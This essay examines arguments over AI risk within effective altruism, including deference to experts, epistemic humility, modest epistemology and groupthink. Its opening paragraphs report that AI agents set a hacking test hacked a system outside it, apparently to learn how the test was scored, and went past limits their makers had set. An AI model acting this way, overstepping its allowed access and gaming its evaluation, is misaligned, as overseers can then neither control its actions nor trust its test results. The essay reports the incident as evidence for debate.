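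METR counted what the agents had done rather than surveying opinions, and OpenAI confirmed the figure for the attackers, as the Washington Examiner also reports. Someone who shares Briggs's distrust of experts from worried communities therefore has less reason to discount METR's investigation.

Briggs had said in advance what evidence would matter. Briggs could not rank general AI above climate change until it existed, but would rank it higher if it existed and was contained, and higher still if there were "points where it almost escaped but didn't". People can argue about whether OpenAI's agents count as general AI, but the incident is close to what Briggs had in mind. The condition is also risky to adopt, since it delays most preparation until dangerous AI exists.

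How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on what they already expected. The agents had been set a hacking test and hacked something outside it, and METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A sceptic can say that careless testing of any powerful software leads to accidents, so the 20 per cent in the invented example should hardly move. Someone more worried would say that the agents ignored a limit their makers had set because it was in the way of a good score, and that a more capable system might become impossible to control in the same way. If they think such an incident is three times as likely if advanced AI would overpower people as if it would not, their 20 per cent becomes 43, and the overall risk rises from about 10 per cent to 22. This argument is still about the ruin in Briggs's parable, and neither the incident nor the time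 horizons are much evidence about whether AI would bring heaven on earth.

Few people are in a position to choose between these readings. One commenter thought people could get the gist of the threat without much technical knowledge or any deference to experts. In this commenter's account, a machine that keeps improving its ability to solve problems will eventually leave people "potentially powerless". The argument is easy to follow, but sceptics dispute the step from solving problems to taking power. Another commenter wrote that robots could already outperform humans in virtually all physical tasks, then withdrew the claim after someone pointed out that robots were still poor at crossing rough terrain and picking fruit. That mistake was easy to correct because anyone can watch a robot try to pick fruit. Readers who want to know whether a future AI would obey its makers have nothing so simple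 to watch, so they have to rely on experts, as the patient relies on the doctor.

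## Deference, group habits and trust in the community's judgement

Readers who rely on experts about AI have to decide which experts to trust, and how far to trust their own reaction to an argument they only partly understand. A commenter named Thomas, who gave the thread's fullest answer, accepted that claims like the one about AI rarely turn out to be true. He believed this one anyway, and thought it justified a career in AI safety, either doing research or recruiting others. Briggs replied that Thomas understood him well and had expressed some of his ideas better than Briggs himself had.

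### Why a convincing argument may prove little

According to Thomas, most people who meet a complicated argument like this one have already heard many convincing arguments that were wrong, so they don't accept one just because it sounds right. The blogger Scott Alexander called this "epistemic learned helplessness" in a 2013 essay of that name, which he reposted with slight edits in 2019.

Alexander learned the lesson from books of pseudohistory. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. He changed his mind again after reading other crackpots. Several argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, since the story of Noah's Flood can't record both the fall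 of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

He also argued from Bayes' rule that if false arguments convince you as often as true ones, being convinced by one is no evidence that it is true, and you should keep the probability you started with. Most people are probably somewhat better judges than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone finds 90 per cent of true arguments convincing and 45 per cent of false ones. A true argument is then twice as likely to convince them as a false one, so being convinced should double their odds, from 1 to 99 (1 per cent) to 2 to 99 (about 2 per cent). A better judge, who finds only 4.5 per cent of false arguments convincing, would reach the 17 per cent of the earlier example.

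Two people can find the same case for AI risk equally persuasive and still hold very different beliefs about the risk, because one of them trusts their own judgement less. More arguments of the same kind won't help that person much, because they need evidence they can check.

Alexander did not recommend this attitude for everything. He trusted his own reasoning except in unfamiliar fields notorious for deceptive arguments. He also thought that people who never develop this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or believe Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Both Velikovsky's readers and people in EA who worry about AI would like to be among those who make such a discovery.

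### Modest epistemology

Thomas thought this caution, taken too far, becomes modest epistemology, the view that people should give their own reasoning little weight when others who seem equally reliable disagree. Thomas said a consistently modest person would have to believe there is a one-in-three chance they are asleep right now. They would also have to give Christianity a 31.1 per cent chance of being the correct religion, Islam 24.9 per cent and Hinduism 15.2 per cent, roughly their shares of the world's population.

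The case for modesty is serious. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement, where each knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on. Hanson and another economist, Tyler Cowen, extended the result to weaker assumptions. If two people understand each other fully and still disagree, at least one has made a mistake, and neither has an obvious right to assume the other made it.

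Yudkowsky, who argued against modesty in a book about when people can expect to outdo the experts, tried to state it as a rule. Under this rule, you place yourself in a broad class, such as people who think they reason better than average, find out how often its members are wrong, and assume that you are wrong as often. You may not appeal to whatever makes you different, because most of the others would say that they are different too. Briggs's post follows nearly the same rule, with past prophecies as the class.

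Yudkowsky thought the rule was absurd because it throws evidence away. He argued that people who are awake can tell that they are awake, even though a dreamer might say the same thing. He also asked a defender of modesty why he did not believe in God when most people do. The man replied, "Just no," which Yudkowsky took as an admission that everyone trusts their own judgement on some questions.

These examples are weaker arguments against milder forms of modesty. One reader of Yudkowsky's chapter said that modest people stop widening the class at something like "people who have academically studied this field". Another pointed to research on forecasting tournaments, in which a careful average of many people's predictions beats almost every individual, and suggested that Yudkowsky enter a tournament.

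Briggs's modesty was also mild. A commenter asked whether Briggs and Thomas differed only in how much they trusted inside and outside views. Briggs thought this accounted for at least a very large share of their disagreement. He called the helplessness "humility" and said it was a matter of degree, placing himself nearer the "epistemically humble end of the spectrum" than Thomas.

### Whether Thomas's confidence is circular

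Thomas agreed with Briggs that EA resembles religious fundamentalists in its readiness to take strange ideas seriously. Thomas thought that unusually many senior people in EA had once been fundamentalists or taken other strange ideas seriously. But Thomas believed that the people working on AI risk reasoned better than most, because they were smarter, thought for longer, encouraged scepticism and practised calibration (learning to be as confident as one's record justifies).

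Thomas also described a "train to crazy town". At each stop the ideas get stranger and acting on them does more than twice as much good, until at some point the ideas stop being correct. Briggs loved the phrase. It describes their disagreement well, since both thought people should stop following the ideas at some point, but neither had a way to recognise that point.

Briggs had dismissed surveys of experts from the worried community as circular. Thomas's defence can look circular too, because someone in EA is vouching for the reasoning of people in EA to show that they should trust their conclusion about AI. Thomas foresaw this objection and wrote that, from the inside, the community was clearly better than most millenarians, who expect a sudden end to the present order. Thomas added that asking only how the community looks "from the outside" would be modest epistemology again, but a millenarian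 could give the same reply.

But Thomas's argument differs from a survey of how many people accept the conclusion about AI, because Thomas was describing how those people think, which outsiders can test on other questions. Things that a well-calibrated person calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and a stranger can score that person's predictions without sharing their beliefs about AI. Thomas gave no scores, so the argument in the thread rests on the community's opinion of itself. Good scores would give outsiders independent evidence of its judgement, though skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to something that has never happened.

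Thomas also relied on talking to colleagues, posting on the Forum and inviting criticism. These are weaker checks because most of the critics would come from the same group.

Yudkowsky's book contains a better example of how trust can grow. He spent about two months writing a lesson on ignoring sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise a session and see what happened. When someone taught the lesson, it failed badly. Yudkowsky became slower to disagree with Salamon because she had been right about something whose outcome he could see. People who predict a catastrophe from AI can't earn trust that way on the main question until it is too late.

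Thomas was "very worried" that the community's reasoning would get worse. When a reader asked whether that was likely within, say, five years, Thomas put the chance at "probably over 10%". Thomas wrote that social movements tend to become unwieldy as they grow, and that some people said EA already had. Thomas found it hard to choose a reference class for the estimate.

### Concessions about deference and conformity

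One commenter had asked many people in EA why they thought AI was such an important risk. They usually gave some version of "a lot of smart people are very worried about it" as one of their first answers. The commenter found this understandable, because it is extremely hard to judge the size of the risk oneself, but thought it unhealthy for so many people to reason this way.

Agreement among many people is weaker evidence when some of them have deferred to others. Suppose ten people have each studied AI separately, and each is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 1 per cent and hears that all ten are worried should double the odds ten times, which gives about 91 per cent. If nine of the ten are worried only because the tenth is, the odds should be doubled only once, which gives about 2 per cent. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, another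 Forum essay, offers a partial remedy for this double counting. Someone might think a claim 80 per cent likely from their own reading of the evidence, and 60 per cent likely after allowing for what others think. The essay recommends that they usually tell others the 80, so that listeners can combine independent views.

Another commenter thought most early converts to AI safety had weighed the arguments carefully, but expected that as the cause grew, later ones would join for more "religious" reasons, such as social conformity, money, organised recruitment and the authority of leaders.

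Some of this growth has since happened. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. It also reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to EA, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. Researchers, funders and staff at AI companies are often friends or partners, and the article warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. The figures don't show why people joined, because AI also became far more capable over the same years, and people who weighed the evidence carefully would have applied in larger numbers too.

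The commenter gave prediction markets as an example of something people in EA believe in on authority. In these markets, people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The commenter thought the markets might well be useful, but that the evidence was still unclear and many people supported them because EA's leaders did.

Someone replied that this made "religious" far too broad. They said that people who study forecasting usually know the limits of prediction markets, and that everyone else has to take some things on trust. Most people believe that handwashing stops covid and that the Earth orbits the Sun because authorities say so and the claims seem to make sense. The replier thought one of these beliefs was probably false, presumably the one about handwashing, but said that such a mistake still wouldn't be religious.

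This is right about the word, but it only partly answers the worry. Trusting astronomers is reasonable because some of them have measured the planets and other people have checked their measurements. The commenter doubted that anyone had done the equivalent for prediction markets. People in EA do at least argue about forecasting in public. For example, Play Podcasts' *EA Forum Podcast (Curated & popular)* lists an April 2026 episode by Marcus Abramovitch called "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It".

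A third reader thanked Briggs for putting into words vague concerns that the reader had only managed to express by asking why people were "going around with Will MacAskill's face on their shirts". MacAskill is a philosopher and one of EA's founders. He has himself written on the Forum that he felt something like social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and that he worried he would think very differently if he had been around different people.

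### Whether the religious habits mean anything

Several readers thought Briggs's list of pledges, diets and gatherings proved little. One pointed out that all community organisations hold gatherings, and most EA meetups are social events or talks, like those of any group interested in a topic. This reader wanted Briggs to compare EA with environmentalism and political parties before calling its habits religious. That would be a fair test, because if a party's members also give money, travel to conferences and discuss texts by their leaders, these habits can't explain why only some groups expect a messiah.

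Another commenter noticed that the people keenest on AI alignment seemed the least interested in tithing and special diets. If so, that counts against Briggs's explanation of the belief, because the believers are the members least likely to follow the community's practices. The same commenter wrote that about half the people others see as EA's leaders don't call themselves effective altruists, whereas it would be hard to imagine leading environmentalists who didn't call themselves environmentalists. The commenter offered no survey to support either impression.

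Richard thought EA differed from religion because its members debate and doubt, while religions tend to demand blind faith. He understates the debate within religions, whose scholars have argued with each other for centuries. His distinction also depends on EA's debate staying healthy, which Thomas did not assume.

One reader worried instead that if people in EA wrongly became convinced that AGI was close, they might decide that ordinary charity was pointless. The reader drew a comparison with a Christian charity that feeds the hungry, which non-Christians can admire without minding that some of its money pays for theologians and cathedrals. Christians, however, are supposed to help the poor even if the Second Coming is tomorrow, and people in EA have no such rule.

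At least one person has since made an argument of this kind, writing in the comments under Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that malaria nets "look a lot worse" if AI kills everyone within a few years. Another commenter replied that a net lasts only three years anyway. A third pointed out that estimates of a net's value assume that the children it saves, mostly under five, will live full lives and earn more for 40 years.

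### Marking the steps taken on trust

A reader who was struggling to form inside views thanked Thomas, and someone replied recommending Buck Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020). Shlegeris borrows an idea from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who has not yet proved a step can type "sorry" there, and Lean will accept the step for now and check the rest. The mathematician then replaces each "sorry" with a proof, often after breaking the step into smaller ones.

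Shlegeris suggests treating arguments about how to do good in the same way, by writing down the steps that lead to your conclusion and marking the ones you can't defend yourself. One step might be "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" (Bostrom is the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*). You can keep believing it, but you now know what kind of news should change your mind.

Shlegeris uses himself as an example. He first accepted the case for AI safety research because superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to give it a good goal. He later realized that he had not considered three objections. AI might gain power gradually, which would make extinction less likely. Some other drastic technology might arrive first. Or it might be too early to do useful work, because nobody yet knew how people would build AGI. He thinks all three objections have good answers, but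 when he first accepted the case he didn't know he needed them.

People who say that smart people are worried could use the method to see which step the smart people are supporting. Someone might trust computer scientists about how fast AI is improving, then notice that they have nobody to trust about whether it would seize power. But they couldn't use the method to check whether their trust is deserved. Shlegeris wrote that people in EA generally have better opinions the longer they have been around, and a commenter replied that this fails wherever the whole community is wrong. If AI risk were not a big deal, long-standing members would have worse opinions about it than newcomers, and nobody inside the community would notice. The commenter wanted people to look for good judgement outside EA as well.

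### How the community's judgement looks now

Yarrow Bouchard thinks the community's judgement about AGI is terrible. In *Disciplined iconoclasm* (2025), Bouchard compares expert opinion to the stock market, which is often wrong but very hard to beat. Someone who wants to correct the experts has to find their errors without introducing new ones, and Bouchard thinks people in EA try this too often and on too many subjects.

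In the comments, Bouchard gave EA's reasoning about AGI an F. Bouchard wrote that many members had apparently never heard the view that language models won't scale up to AGI, that some mocked leading researchers who disagreed with them, and that one prominent person had answered a critical essay without reading it. Another commenter, Denkenberger, who had published about ten papers related to AI, agreed that these were bad examples but said that people in EA often discussed whether current methods would reach AGI. Denkenberger gave both the Forum and academia an A-minus. Bouchard replied that papers on AI risk generally assume some probability of AGI and don't examine the technical obstacles to it.

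Matthews judges the community by how its predictions turned out. Then a journalist, he attended an EA conference in 2015 and was dismayed to find most people there talking about AI. He wrote an article for Vox warning that the movement was being distracted from the world's poorest people. He had deferred to the mainstream, assuming that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong, and he trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more" than before. He also praises two forecasters from this circle, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for AI in 2025 were very accurate except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

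This is the kind of evidence that Thomas's argument lacked, because the predictions could be checked against what happened. However, Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so Briggs might count him as part of an adjacent community, although he was a sceptic first. He also chose this group after it had turned out to be right, and he mentions another group of futurists, the Extropians, whose similar speculation went badly wrong. The predictions he praises are mainly about how fast AI would progress and how much it would matter. One commenter, who had thought AI "a nothingburger", accepted that the safety community had been right about that, and even too pessimistic about the speed, but said that whether its work had done much to reduce the risk was "a different debate".
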